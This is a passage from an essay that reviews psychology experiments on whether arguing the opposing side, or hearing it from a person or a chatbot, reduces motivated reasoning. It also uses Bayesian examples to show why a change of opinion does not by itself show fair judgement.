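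This evidence is valuable because Greenwald measured both how people judged arguments and what they believed afterward, which few other studies of the advice do. The experiment was small, though. The assignment clearly affected students' judgments overall, but the comparison with students who had nothing to write is weaker because it was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.03) and Greenwald recruited those students after the main experiment.

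An even split also doesn't necessarily mean that a student judged the arguments fairly. A student could score 0 by calling all ten valid or by tossing a coin for each. To find out whether students had become better judges, Greenwald would have needed to mix arguments he knew to be strong with others he knew to be weak.

Greenwald concluded that preparing to argue the other side makes people impartial. However, his numbers fit another explanation about equally well, which is that the assignment gave students a second bias that roughly cancelled out the first. Suppose students lean towards their own view by an amount *a*, and having a side to argue pushes them towards that side by an amount *b*. Averaging the two columns of the table gives:

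- defending one's own view: *a* + *b* = 3.98
- writing nothing: *a* = 2.72
- arguing for the other view: *a* − *b* = 0.85

The first two lines imply that *b* is about 1.3, and the last two imply that it is about 1.9. The groups were so small that both estimates could reflect the same true value. So the assignment may have pushed everyone by a similar amount towards the side they had to argue, and some students may have looked impartial only because their two biases pointed in opposite directions.

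A preliminary experiment with 66 students gives this explanation some support. Students who expected to argue for the other view ended up leaning slightly towards it, by 1.58 points in one group and 1.81 in the other on a scale from −12 to 12, whereas an impartial reader would have no reason to favour either view. But this lean was not quite statistically significant, and Greenwald had told these students to consider how relevant the arguments were to their essays. He suspected that some had simply marked the arguments they could use, so he changed the instructions for the main experiment.

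Greenwald ended both experiments before anyone wrote an essay. After the students had judged the arguments, he asked for their opinions again, and these had moved towards the side he had assigned them. On a 20-point scale where higher scores favoured specialised education, students in the main experiment averaged 12.0 if they expected to argue for it and 9.4 if they expected to argue against it. Someone who writes a steelman may therefore get part of the effect while still reading up on the subject.

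Greenwald warned that this open-mindedness might extend only to arguments that are new to people. Few students in 1969 had much practice debating the college curriculum. Someone who has argued about abortion for years already has replies to most of the points she would put in a steelman, and she may still find those replies convincing as she writes.

### Whose case to write

One natural way to write the opposing case is to imagine being a typical opponent and write what that person would say. Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019) describes experiments in which Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker tested this approach.

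In the first experiment, 484 Reddit users who had been active in political discussions rated their support for universal health care from 0 to 100. The researchers invented another user, a 22-year-old white man from Ohio whose politics were the opposite of each participant's, and told participants they would be discussing the issue with him. Everyone then came up with reasons for the view they opposed, half of them from the man's perspective after picturing his life, experiences and feelings.

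People who only came up with reasons moved an average of 1.52 points towards the other view, while those who took the man's perspective moved 0.39. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open to Their Beliefs* reports that those who took his perspective were also less receptive to the arguments, and that the researchers got the same results when they repeated the experiment with 998 people.

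The researchers think the reason is values. People who had taken the man's perspective said their arguments fitted their own values slightly less well than people who had not (3.27 compared with 3.53 on a seven-point scale). In Waikar (2019), *Why Putting Yourself in Their Shoes Might Backfire*, Tormala gives the example of a liberal who imagines being a conservative. She comes up with stereotypically conservative arguments against universal health care, which do not appeal to her. Without that exercise, she comes up with arguments against the policy that a liberal might accept. Catapano says people who did the exercise wrote arguments that the other side might well use, but those arguments appealed to the other side's values.

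If this explanation is right, imagining an opponent who shares one's values should not have the same drawback. In a second experiment, the researchers asked about 1,200 people about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One group came up with arguments for the view they opposed. Another did so from the perspective of opponents with a different political ideology, and a third from the perspective of people who shared their ideology but disagreed with them about basic income.

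People who only came up with arguments moved 5.51 points, and those who imagined opponents with a different ideology moved 1.72. Those who imagined like-minded opponents were more receptive than the first group and changed their attitudes much more. The researchers had expected the disadvantage of perspective-taking to disappear in this group, but not such a large benefit.

Some accounts overstate these results. Pacific Standard's *Considering Your Opponent’s Perspective Isn’t Likely to Change Your View* reported that taking an opponent's perspective can harden people's positions, but on average people in those groups still moved slightly towards the other side. Tormala says that perspective-taking undid the benefit of coming up with arguments and did not polarise people further. The size of that benefit is also hard to judge. A shift of 1.52 points out of 100 is very small, and everyone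 in these experiments came up with arguments, so there was no comparison group to show how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

The success of the like-minded opponent might also have little to do with fair reasoning. Rucker suggests that people dislike disagreeing with others like themselves and may adjust their views to fit in. If so, imagining a like-minded opponent has the same problem as engaging a likeable advocate. The researchers measured attitudes and receptiveness, which don't show whether people judged the arguments more fairly.

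Still, the experiments suggest whose case to write. A hunter who opposes a gun-storage law will probably get more from asking why another hunter might support it than from asking why a campaigner in the city does. This is close to Galef's advice to find an opponent who shares a premise or core value.

### Believing whatever one argues

If arguing for a view pushes people towards it whether or not it is true, steelmanning could create bias as well as remove it. Debating competitions are a good place to look for this effect because experienced debaters argue for positions they did not choose. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The paper opens with John Stuart Mill's suggestion that in most great controversies both sides were right in what they affirmed and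 wrong in what they denied, so each needed to do little more than add the other's views to its own.

At these competitions, the organisers announce a motion and randomly assign each team to argue for or against it. Debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare, without research, for a debate of about an hour. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement.

The researchers surveyed debaters at the start of the competition, after they had prepared for each debate, and again after each debate ended. They asked how likely it was that certain factual statements were true, such as whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought that the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also asked how likely the side proposing the motion was to win most of the debates in other rooms, which depends on the strength of the case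 and not on the debater's skill. Debaters had a better chance of winning a cash prize if their answers were accurate. The debaters also divided some money between a neutral charity and one whose work favoured one side of the motion.

Debaters who would later argue for and against the motions started with the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for a motion thought that facts supporting it were 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 6 points more confident that the motion's supporters would win elsewhere. These gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two sides did not clearly differ in how they divided the money.

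A debater who comes to favor a side because she was randomly assigned to it is biased. She is equally likely to be assigned to defend a motion whether it is a good idea or a bad one, so the assignment should not change her beliefs. In other experiments, participants might have a reason to change their minds if they think the researchers asked them to defend a view because it was sound, but debaters know that the draw is random.

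Part of the explanation is that debaters spent their preparation time looking for arguments for their own side. They came up with almost one more argument for that side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. Debaters could have allowed for this one-sided search, but on average they did not do so enough.

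The bias also seems to have made debaters less accurate. The adjudicators at the online competitions answered the same factual questions without a side to argue. Their answers gave them a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65% for debaters. The adjudicators may have known more, though, since they were not randomly assigned to that role.

Hearing the other side did not remove the bias. After an hour of debate, the gap in factual beliefs was 5 points, not significantly smaller than before, and the gap in confidence was if anything slightly larger. About 80% of the gap in factual beliefs was still there the next day. Debaters had listened to their opponents, since at the online competitions the average number of arguments they could give for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5.

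Higher stakes and experience did not reliably help either. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias in their factual beliefs as others, but just as much in their confidence. The debating community apparently knows about this bias but still shows it. When the researchers asked adjudicators to predict the gap between the two sides, the adjudicators were almost exactly right about confidence and overestimated the gap in factual beliefs by about a third.

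Someone who hasn't made up her mind about rent control may come to favour it after writing the best case she can for it, because that was the side she happened to write about. The danger is worse for someone whose view was right to begin with. A nurse who believes, on good evidence, that a vaccine is safe could write such a persuasive case against it that her own view became less accurate.

A defender can reply that people who write a steelman usually start with a bias, whereas the two groups of debaters started with similar views. Arguing for a position shifts people towards it, which divides two groups who agree but can correct the view of someone who leans too far the other way. The same process may explain Greenwald's results. But the shift may be too small or too large. Its size depends on how hard someone argues, and how hard she should argue depends on how biased she was, which she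 doesn't know.

The debates provide some evidence for the reply. Schwardmann and colleagues looked at whether debaters' own politics affected their beliefs, regardless of which side they had to argue. After preparing, debaters whose politics matched a motion rated facts supporting it 4.6 points more likely to be true than other debaters did. After the debate, the gap was 1.4 points, and the political gap in donations had also shrunk. The researchers suggest that this happened because many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so the debate did not reinforce their political views the way it reinforced their assigned side. However, the margins of error are wide enough that the fall in the factual gap could be due to chance. Everyone also heard both sides, so it is unclear how much of the change came from arguing against one's own politics.

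Another reply is that debaters want to win in front of an audience and judges, while someone writing a steelman alone has nobody to beat. This difference may well matter, and Schwardmann and colleagues accept that their results may not apply when people are trying to reach agreement. But self-persuasion also occurs outside tournaments. The laboratory studies they reviewed found effects about five times as large, on average, as those in the debates. Most of those studies also gave people something to gain from being persuasive, such as a better settlement or a sales commission, and the researchers suspect that journals' preference for striking results inflated the average.

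Steelmanning also looks better when compared with arguing for one's own side, which many people would otherwise be doing. In Greenwald's study, students judged arguments most one-sidedly when they expected to defend what they already believed, although the difference from students with nothing to write was not statistically significant. If someone spends her evenings defending her views online, an hour on the opposing case at least interrupts a habit that is probably making her more biased.

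### Looking for holes in one's own case

People may be able to find the gaps in their own case without arguing for the other side. Babcock and colleagues tested this with 98 business students, paired as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both students in each pair read the same 27 pages of material and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading it. They then had half an hour to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes. The outcome counted towards their course grades.

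In earlier experiments with this case, students playing the plaintiff predicted awards almost twice as large as students playing the defendant did. This is the same kind of bias the debaters showed, because the students had no stake in the accident until the researchers gave them a role.

After reading the material, students in about half the pairs read a note explaining that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The note included the instruction to "list the weaknesses in your own case". Without the note, plaintiffs' predictions were about $21,800 higher than defendants'. With it, the gap was about $4,700, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%, and average legal costs halved.

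The note also told each side which way its predictions were likely to be wrong, so some students may have adjusted their guesses without thinking much about their case. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Babcock and Loewenstein had earlier found that simply telling people about the bias made no difference. People expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune themselves. A smaller gap also doesn't prove greater accuracy, since both sides could have converged on the wrong figure.

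Loewenstein also tested a task much closer to steelmanning, in which people wrote an essay about the other side's point of view. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, this did not remove the bias, but having people list the holes in their own case helped a bit. One possible reason is that people can state an opponent's case well and still assume that their own case answers it. Catapano's participants wrote arguments that the other side might really use and barely changed their minds. It is harder to assume that one's case answers a weakness one has just admitted, so anyone who writes a steelman should probably finish by listing the points in it that they can't answer.

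## Hearing an opponent compared with arguing the opponent's side

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) argues that people should make up the other side's case themselves only if they can find nobody who believes it. He says that someone who can't answer the arguments against an opinion has no grounds for preferring it, even if it is right. People need to hear those arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers, who then refute them.

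Mill allowed one exception, for important truths that have no opponents left. In that case, he wanted people to imagine opponents and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could think of. This is very like steelmanning, but Mill approved of it only as a fallback.

A believer might be better than a steelman for three reasons, none of which requires the believer to be likeable. Believers usually know arguments that their opponents have never heard, and they can answer back when someone dismisses one too quickly. A well-informed person playing the part could do both. But Mill also seems to have thought that people feel the force of an argument more when the speaker means it, and only a real opponent can be sincere.

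### Whether a steelman is really the other side's view

Some critics go further than Mill and say that a steelman often isn't the opponent's argument at all. Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, calls steelmanning a useful skill that most arguments don't need. He thinks that replacing someone's argument with a better one makes it harder to see what that person believes. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, saying that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a steelman is usually weaker than the original.

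Ozy Brennan argued against steelmanning in a 2016 post, using the example of a Marxist and a liberal. In a comment on JP Addison's *In favor of steelmanning* (2023), Brendan Mooney explains Brennan's concern that if you present the other person's argument in the form that seems strongest to you, you may miss what they are saying, including their most important insights. A liberal who steelmans Marxism might, for instance, end up with a case for stronger unions and higher inheritance taxes, which she already half believed in.

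A serious problem with using steelmanning to reduce motivated reasoning is that the person deciding which opposing arguments are strong is the same person whose judgement is in doubt.

Bensinger prefers the ideological Turing test. According to EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test*, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011. Caplan was replying to the economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can talk coherently about the conservative view because they listen to conservatives. Matuschak, in *Ideological Turing test*, quotes the passage and calls it self-congratulatory. In the test, opponents can say whether someone has got their view right, which gives it an outside standard that a steelman lacks.

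Americans seem to be better at imitating their political opponents than Krugman or Caplan might have expected. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a 1,648-person study by Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols. They randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to write 100 words beginning either "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because", then checked whether other people could tell which writers really belonged to the party they claimed. Members of both parties imitated the other side convincingly.

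Writing a hundred words on why you belong to a party is an easy version of the test, and someone could pass it by repeating the other side's slogans. Bensinger says he cares whether people understand an opponent's reasoning, not whether they can imitate how the opponent talks. Still, the result suggests that partisans often know roughly what the other side thinks and dislike it anyway. Experimental History also reports that 83% of Democrats view Republicans unfavourably, and that Republicans feel much the same about Democrats.

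Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, use a version of the test on three divisive topics in Britain, with 200 people from each side of each topic. They treat it as a measure of open-mindedness that doesn't rely on self-report. That is an improvement on a questionnaire, but someone can know the other side's case thoroughly, as a good barrister does, without being open to persuasion.

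Defenders of steelmanning reply that its critics are answering a different question. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Zack M. Davis (2024) writes that the goal is usually to learn about the world, not about what other people believe. Davis couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and sees no great need to. But if someone makes a flawed criticism of Davis's ideas, repairing it might expose a real weakness, while refuting it as stated would teach Davis nothing. Programmers do the same when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes. Davis concedes that some people make an argument worse when they think they are improving it, and that they should try the ideological Turing test first.

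Addison similarly says that a steelman is meant to benefit the person who makes it. Suppose Addison doesn't much like dogs, and a friend suggests getting one to cheer up. Hearing how joyful dogs are doesn't persuade Addison, but the friend's remark that a dog makes the house feel less empty gives Addison the idea of getting a cat. The example suits Addison's purpose, but it also illustrates the critics' complaint, because the friend was recommending a dog and Addison never reconsiders dogs.

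The experiments by Catapano, Tormala and Rucker support the defenders on the narrow question of what changes people's minds. People changed their views less when they argued as a typical opponent would, which is close to preparing for an ideological Turing test. But the more persuasive arguments were closer to people's own values, and a person persuaded only by those has not considered the others much.

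### Sincere dissenters and assigned ones

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested Mill's idea that an opponent's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation claim with what seemed to be three other people, whose statements the researchers had programmed. Two of them agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high payment, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases, so only the participant's belief about the speaker differed.

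Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held, and did less fresh thinking than those who had heard a sincere dissenter. Taber and Lodge blamed this same reaction for hardening people's views, though here a polite and openly artificial disagreement produced it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, which is more useful than a list of thoughts. They also looked for a version of the devil's advocate that would work better. Participants in some groups knew that the advocate really held the position he or she was arguing for, others knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and others did not know the advocate's view. The sincere dissenter did better than all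 three kinds of devil's advocate.

Surprisingly, the devil's advocate failed even when that person believed the case. Such a person meets Mill's requirement about belief, but being told to argue seems to have spoiled the effect. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, whereas "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". There is little point in trying to change the mind of someone who is performing a task.

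If so, this is a problem for anyone who steelmans alone, since she knows that her own devil's advocate is performing a task. But Nemeth's participants listened to a devil's advocate, while people who write a steelman act as one, which could affect them differently. The outcomes Nemeth measured are also only loosely related to motivated reasoning, and few participants probably had strong feelings about the size of a stranger's compensation.

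### Hearing the other side from a chatbot

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, found that a chatbot worked rather well as an opponent, although on Nemeth's account it should do poorly because nobody thinks it sincerely believes what it argues. They also ran the most direct comparison between hearing the other side's case and making it.

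Zhu and colleagues recruited 527 American Democrats and Republicans online and told them they were helping to collect data for training AI. Most of them, 469, argued with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about an issue such as postal voting or oil and gas drilling. The researchers asked them to imagine an outspoken acquaintance at a party and to take the opposite side from whatever this person said. For some participants, the chatbot opened with a position they disagreed with, so they defended their own view and heard the case against it. For the others, it opened with a position they agreed with, so they had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it. The conversation typically took about 16 minutes.

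Zhu and colleagues expected people who argued against their own view to change more than people who defended their view and heard the other side. Instead, those who defended their own view moved further towards the opposing view (d = 0.20) and softened more towards people who disagreed with them (d = 0.21). Both differences between the groups are small.

The measure of softening was the gap between people's ratings of those who shared their view on the issue and those who didn't. Only about 15% of the advantage on this measure was consistent with people having changed their minds about the issue. The rest must have come from something else, such as learning that the other side had better reasons than they had assumed. Opinions shifted on the topic discussed but not on three other issues.

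Zhu and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner, which makes the experiment directly relevant to likeability. The adversarial version used phrases like "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win, while the collaborative version used phrases like "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground. A person who defends her own view against a friendly chatbot is in much the same position as someone who follows Galef's advice, at least if likeable means having a warm manner.

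For the people in that position, the friendly manner made no significant difference. The gap in their ratings of the two sides shrank by 0.27 standard deviations after a collaborative conversation and by 0.34 after an adversarial one. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that an adversarial opponent would harden people's views, but found no sign of this. The adversarial manner, with phrases like "No offense, but...", was much milder than the tirades in Velez and Liu's experiments, so the result fits the other evidence that opponents need to avoid insults but don't need much charm.

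The chatbot's collaborative manner did help people who were arguing against their own view. Their ratings of the two sides moved closer together than those of people who faced the adversarial version (d = 0.26), and they reported understanding the other side's perspective better. In these conversations, though, the chatbot was defending what the participant already believed, so the result does not show that a likeable advocate of the opposing view helps.

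Liking may not explain much of the result, either. A chatbot that keeps trying to win gives people reasons to think they were right all along, just as they are trying to think of reasons they might be wrong. One that looks for common ground leaves some of their points unchallenged. If people had simply used liking as a shortcut to agreement, the friendlier chatbot should have drawn them back towards their own side. But the result concerns feelings towards opponents, not opinions on the issue, so it can't rule out that shortcut.

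The two versions differed in the chatbot's goal as well as its tone. A chatbot's politeness may also have less effect on people than warmth from someone they know. These limitations mean the result doesn't settle whether likeability helps, though it still provides no evidence that it does.

### What happens without anyone arguing back

Most people who write a steelman do so without an AI defending their original view. To represent this ordinary exercise, Zhu and colleagues had 58 people write an essay alone, some for their own side and some for the other. Among people defending their own view, those who heard a chatbot's objections changed their opinions more than those who wrote an essay and heard none (d = 0.43), as one would expect.

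Among people arguing against their own view, debating a chatbot did not reduce hostility to opponents significantly more than writing an essay did (d = 0.08). Those who debated the chatbot also reported understanding the other side's perspective less well than the essay writers did (d = 0.53). Zhu and colleagues suggest that people were less willing to reconsider their real opinion because they had seen a knowledgeable chatbot defend it eloquently.

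Hearing an opponent therefore came out ahead partly because the people arguing the opponent's side did so under a handicap. The most useful comparison would be between hearing an able opponent and writing the opponent's case undisturbed. The experiment had only 58 people across both kinds of essay, too few to settle that question, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it was too small to support strong claims about what the chatbot added.

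In the groups told to argue against their own view, 17.3% of participants did not argue against the chatbot. Zhu and colleagues kept them in the analysis, which preserves the random assignment but probably makes the exercise seem less effective than it is for people who do it. The pattern was similar but less clear among only those who complied, who may have been unusually open-minded to begin with.

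Zhu and colleagues invited participants back two weeks later to do the same task on another issue. By then, those who had argued against their own view rated themselves as better at seeing other people's perspectives in general (d = 0.17 for the change between sessions), although they had shown no such change straight after the first conversation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these people forgot the chatbot's rebuttals sooner than the arguments they had worked out for themselves. Psychologists call such delayed persuasion a sleeper effect.

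The evidence for this idea is thin. Zhu and colleagues had not planned this analysis and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. About a third of participants did not return for the second session, and the comparison with essay writers was based on ten people. Measured from the start of the first session to the end of the second, the change was no longer statistically significant. The immediate benefit of hearing the other side did not clearly last either. When participants who had defended their own view came back, their hostility to opponents had rebounded, although the questions were now about opponents on a different issue.

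### Debating another student

An experiment with human opponents produced nearly the reverse result. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) turned Caplan's test into a game. They randomly assigned 203 students to argue for their own side or the other side on issues such as abortion and public health rules. Fellow students then judged who had the best argument and who was only pretending to believe what they argued, and anyone who did well on both earned a bonus. This rewarded students for making the other side's case as its supporters would, as Bensinger wants, instead of improving it to suit themselves.

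All 203 students had 25 minutes to prepare. Then 153 debated another student for 25 minutes in an anonymous text chat, and the other 50 wrote an essay. The students gave their opinions on a five-point scale and rated how warmly they felt towards people on each side of the issue. The typical participant took a follow-up survey about two weeks later.

The table shows how much each group changed. Positive numbers mean movement towards the opposing view, or more warmth towards whichever side the student liked less. Numbers marked "about" come from subtraction, using the differences between groups that Gamba and colleagues report.

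| What students did | Opinion, straight after | Opinion, at follow-up | Warmth, straight after | Warmth, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the opposing side | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Debated for the opposing side | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Debated for their own side | 0.18 | about 0.29 | about 0.16 | about 0.16 |
| Wrote for their own side | 0.12 | about −0.06 | −0.11 | about −0.02 |

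Gamba and colleagues say they measured warmth from 0 to 100, but with groups this small they could hardly have detected a half-point shift on that scale. The warmth figures must be in some other unit, so only their direction and relative size mean much. The shares of students who felt warmer are easier to interpret. Among those who had written for the opposing side, the share fell from about 60% straight after the exercise to 38% at the follow-up. Among those who had debated for the opposing side, it went from around 45% to nearly half.

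The two middle rows come closest to comparing hearing an opponent with arguing the opponent's side. Immediately after the debate, students who had argued the opposing side had moved 0.42 points further than students who had defended their own side and heard the other. By the follow-up, the difference had halved to 0.21 and was not statistically significant. The difference in warmth was not significant at either point. So arguing the other side clearly changed opinions more at first, but much of that difference might not have lasted.

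Students who defended their own view in a debate also moved slightly towards the other side. Those who defended it in writing, and so heard nothing from the other side, showed no clear change.

Gamba and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between writing and debating. Writing for the opposing side produced the largest immediate gain in warmth, but only the gain from debating was still detectable at the follow-up. They conclude that people's feelings change durably only if they defend the opposing view against a live opponent.

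The evidence for this is weak. Students were randomly assigned a side to argue for, but they were not randomly assigned to write or debate. The debates took place in the 2023–24 academic year and the writing sessions in autumn 2024, shortly after a presidential election, which could easily have affected how warmly students felt towards their opponents. The two sets of students were similar in politics and background, but that doesn't remove the effect of the election. Only about 60% of students answered the follow-up, leaving 13 in the group that had written for the opposing side. With so few people, a lasting gain could have gone undetected, and the researchers could not reliably tell whether the groups differed in warmth.

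In the ideological Turing test, students whom the judges found authentic, or who gave the best argument, did not change their opinions or feelings reliably more than the others. Immediately after the exercise, students who succeeded at both had, if anything, changed slightly less. Working on the other side's case seems to change people whether or not they do it well. This weakens one argument for preferring the test to a steelman, although the test is still the better check on whether someone has understood the other side.

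Gamba and colleagues also found that debaters were no more likely to change their views a lot when their partners did, and they infer that the outcome did not depend on the particular partner. That inference is too strong to count against the advice to choose one's opponent carefully, because a charming debater could change a partner's mind without changing his own. The researchers did not measure whether students liked their partners, and the anonymous chat gave students little basis for liking or disliking them.

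### Why the two experiments disagree

In Zhu's experiment, people who heard the other side changed more than people who argued for it, while Gamba's found the reverse. Differences between the opponents probably explain much of this. Zhu's participants heard the opposing case from a chatbot that could produce a fluent answer to anything they wrote. Gamba's students heard it from another student who had prepared for 25 minutes and did not believe it, because the researchers had paired students who agreed with each other and had one of them switch sides. A student who defended her own view therefore faced the sort of devil's advocate that Nemeth warns about. She might have guessed that her opponent was pretending, since spotting pretenders was part of the game.

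Preparation probably matters too. Schwardmann's debaters had already come to favour their assigned side after 15 minutes of preparing, and Greenwald's students became more even-handed before they started writing. Gamba's students had time for this to happen, but Zhu's participants had to start replying to a provocative remark almost at once, and they met the defence of their real opinion before they had thought of much to say against it. Zhu's participants also had less reason to try. Gamba's students had said beforehand that they were willing to discuss the issue, and they could earn a substantial part of their payment by being convincing. Zhu and colleagues offered some participants an extra £1, which did not make them feel any better about their opponents.

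In both experiments, arguing for the other side seemed to have less effect when someone defended the participants' existing view, though neither experiment was designed to test this. Zhu's essay writers reported a better understanding of the other side than people who argued with the chatbot. Gamba's essay writers moved further at first than the debaters did, although other differences between the sessions could explain that. The weaker effect may be reasonable, because if the defender gave good answers, people should have found the case they were making less convincing.

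Neither experiment tested Mill's rule, because nobody in them heard the other side from a person who believed it. Zhu's results show that opinions can shift without a sincere opponent. Nemeth's suggest that sincerity gets people to think for themselves, a different benefit that neither Zhu nor Gamba measured. Opinion change seems to depend on how good a version of the opposing case a person meets and how long she spends on it. She will probably do better to listen to an able opponent, even one who isn't especially friendly, than to write the opposing case herself. She has more reason to write it if she can find only weak opponents.

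## Whether a changed mind is a less biased mind

Zhu's and Gamba's experiments, like most research on hearing the other side, measured how much people's views changed. To tell whether someone judged the case fairly, we also need to know how much her view should have changed. It might change too little because she doesn't want to agree, or too much because she likes the person she is talking to.

### How far a fair reader would move

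When we know how strong a piece of evidence is, Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a coffee drinker is 80% confident that coffee is harmless, or odds of 4 to 1. A friend who gave it up shows her a study whose result is three times as likely if coffee is harmful as if it is harmless. The likelihood ratio is 3 against her view, so she should divide her odds by 3, which leaves 1.33 to 1, or 57%. Her confidence falls by 23 points, but she still thinks coffee is probably harmless. Someone can therefore hear a strong argument and keep her opinion without being biased.

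Formally, her update is unbiased if she uses the evidence's true likelihood ratio. Her earlier belief about coffee is already in the odds she starts with, so she shouldn't count it again when she weighs the study.

If she halves the weight of the study because it is unwelcome, she treats the ratio as 1.5 and her confidence falls only to 73%. If she has no stake in coffee but doubles the weight because she likes her friend, she treats the ratio as 6 and her confidence falls to 40%. If she makes both mistakes, they cancel and she ends up at 57%.

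The friend also tells her about a coffee drinker who died young. Such stories are equally easy to find whether or not coffee is harmful, so this one has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. The table shows her confidence that coffee is harmless after hearing only the study or only the story.

| How she weighs what she hears | After the study (ratio 3) | After the story (ratio 1) |
|---|---|---|
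| Fairly | 57% | 80% |
| Halves it because it is unwelcome | 73% | 89% |
| Doubles it because she likes her friend | 40% | 67% |
| Does both | 57% | 80% |

If an experiment measured only how much each reader's confidence changed, the charmed reader would appear to be the most open-minded of the four, although she lost 13 points of confidence because of a worthless story. The motivated reader's 89% is backfire. She halves the ratio from 1 to 0.5, so she treats a feeble argument against her view as evidence for her view.

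The bottom row is the best defence of Galef's advice against the objection that liking is a bias. The reader in that row has two biases, but she reaches the right answer after both the study and the story. Liking can therefore correct for motivated reasoning even if it doesn't make her reasoning fairer.

But this works only if the two biases are the same size. If her friend's charm multiplies the weight of the study by 1.5 instead of 2, she ends up at 64%, and if it triples the weight, she ends up at 47%. She can't choose a friend who is likeable to just the right degree, because she can't observe either bias. Her own motivated reasoning feels objective to her, which Kunda calls the "illusion of objectivity", and the effect of her friend's charm can seem like a sensible judgement of character, as it did when Chaiken's students took a friendly administrator for an expert one.

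A likeable opponent may also make people fairer to unwelcome evidence without stopping them from giving welcome evidence too much weight. Suppose the coffee drinker has dropped from 80% to 57%, then reads an article in favour of coffee with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A fair reader would rise to 67%. If she doubles the ratio because the evidence is welcome, she returns to 80%.

All these figures assume that a bias multiplies the weight of every argument by the same amount, but a defensive reader might instead respond too weakly to differences in quality. She might treat a ratio of 3 as about 1.7 and still see that a worthless story is worthless. If a likeable friend corrected this, her confidence would fall from 80% to 57% after the study, rather than to 70%, and the story still wouldn't change her view. That would be a real improvement in judgement, roughly the one Galef and Haidt promise.

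### Why the usual experiments cannot isolate the bias

Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a real political argument. Little and Nunnari point out that knowing what someone believed before and after hearing an argument isn't enough to tell whether she updated correctly.

Researchers usually try to get round this by comparing groups. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two standard ways. In "outcome switching", everyone reads the same description of a study's methods, but some learn that the study reached a politically welcome conclusion and others that it reached an unwelcome one. In "party cues", everyone gets the same information, but some think it comes from their own side and others think it comes from the other side. If the two groups judge the material differently, researchers tend to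 conclude that motivation caused the difference.

That conclusion follows only if the groups differ only in motivation. Tappin and colleagues argue that the groups often differ in other ways that affect reasoning. For instance, an unwelcome result is usually also surprising, and people may have had reasons to distrust the other party's sources before the experiment. Biased and unbiased people can therefore produce the same results. Hutmacher and colleagues credit the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) with naming this problem "observational equivalence."

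A small calculation shows how closely they can match. Two hypothetical people have no preferences about capital punishment, but one is 80% confident that it deters murder and the other is 80% confident that it doesn't. Both believe that half of all studies are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are no more accurate than a coin toss. They then read that a study found no deterrent effect.

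The first person should now think there is a 34% chance that the study is sound, and the second should think 60%. Both are following Bayes' rule, even though the result looks just like biased assimilation. Both should also divide their odds on deterrence by about 2.3, which takes the first from 80% to 63% and the second from 20% to 10%. In Guess and Coppock's capital punishment experiment, too, each side rated the report it disagreed with lower, but people on both sides moved towards the evidence by similar amounts. So the low ratings don't settle whether anyone was biased. Celniker and Ditto found that people's wishes, as well as their beliefs, predict their ratings, which suggests that motivation plays some part.

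The first person would be wrong to use her low opinion of the study as a further reason to ignore it. She would stop at about 70% instead of 63% because she had counted her original belief twice. Lord, Ross and Lepper came close to endorsing this when they wrote that people may reasonably give greater credence to studies that agree with a well-founded belief. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), objects that people who did so would reach different conclusions depending on which evidence they saw first. He thinks the order shouldn't matter, which is also the principle behind Little and Nunnari's experiments.

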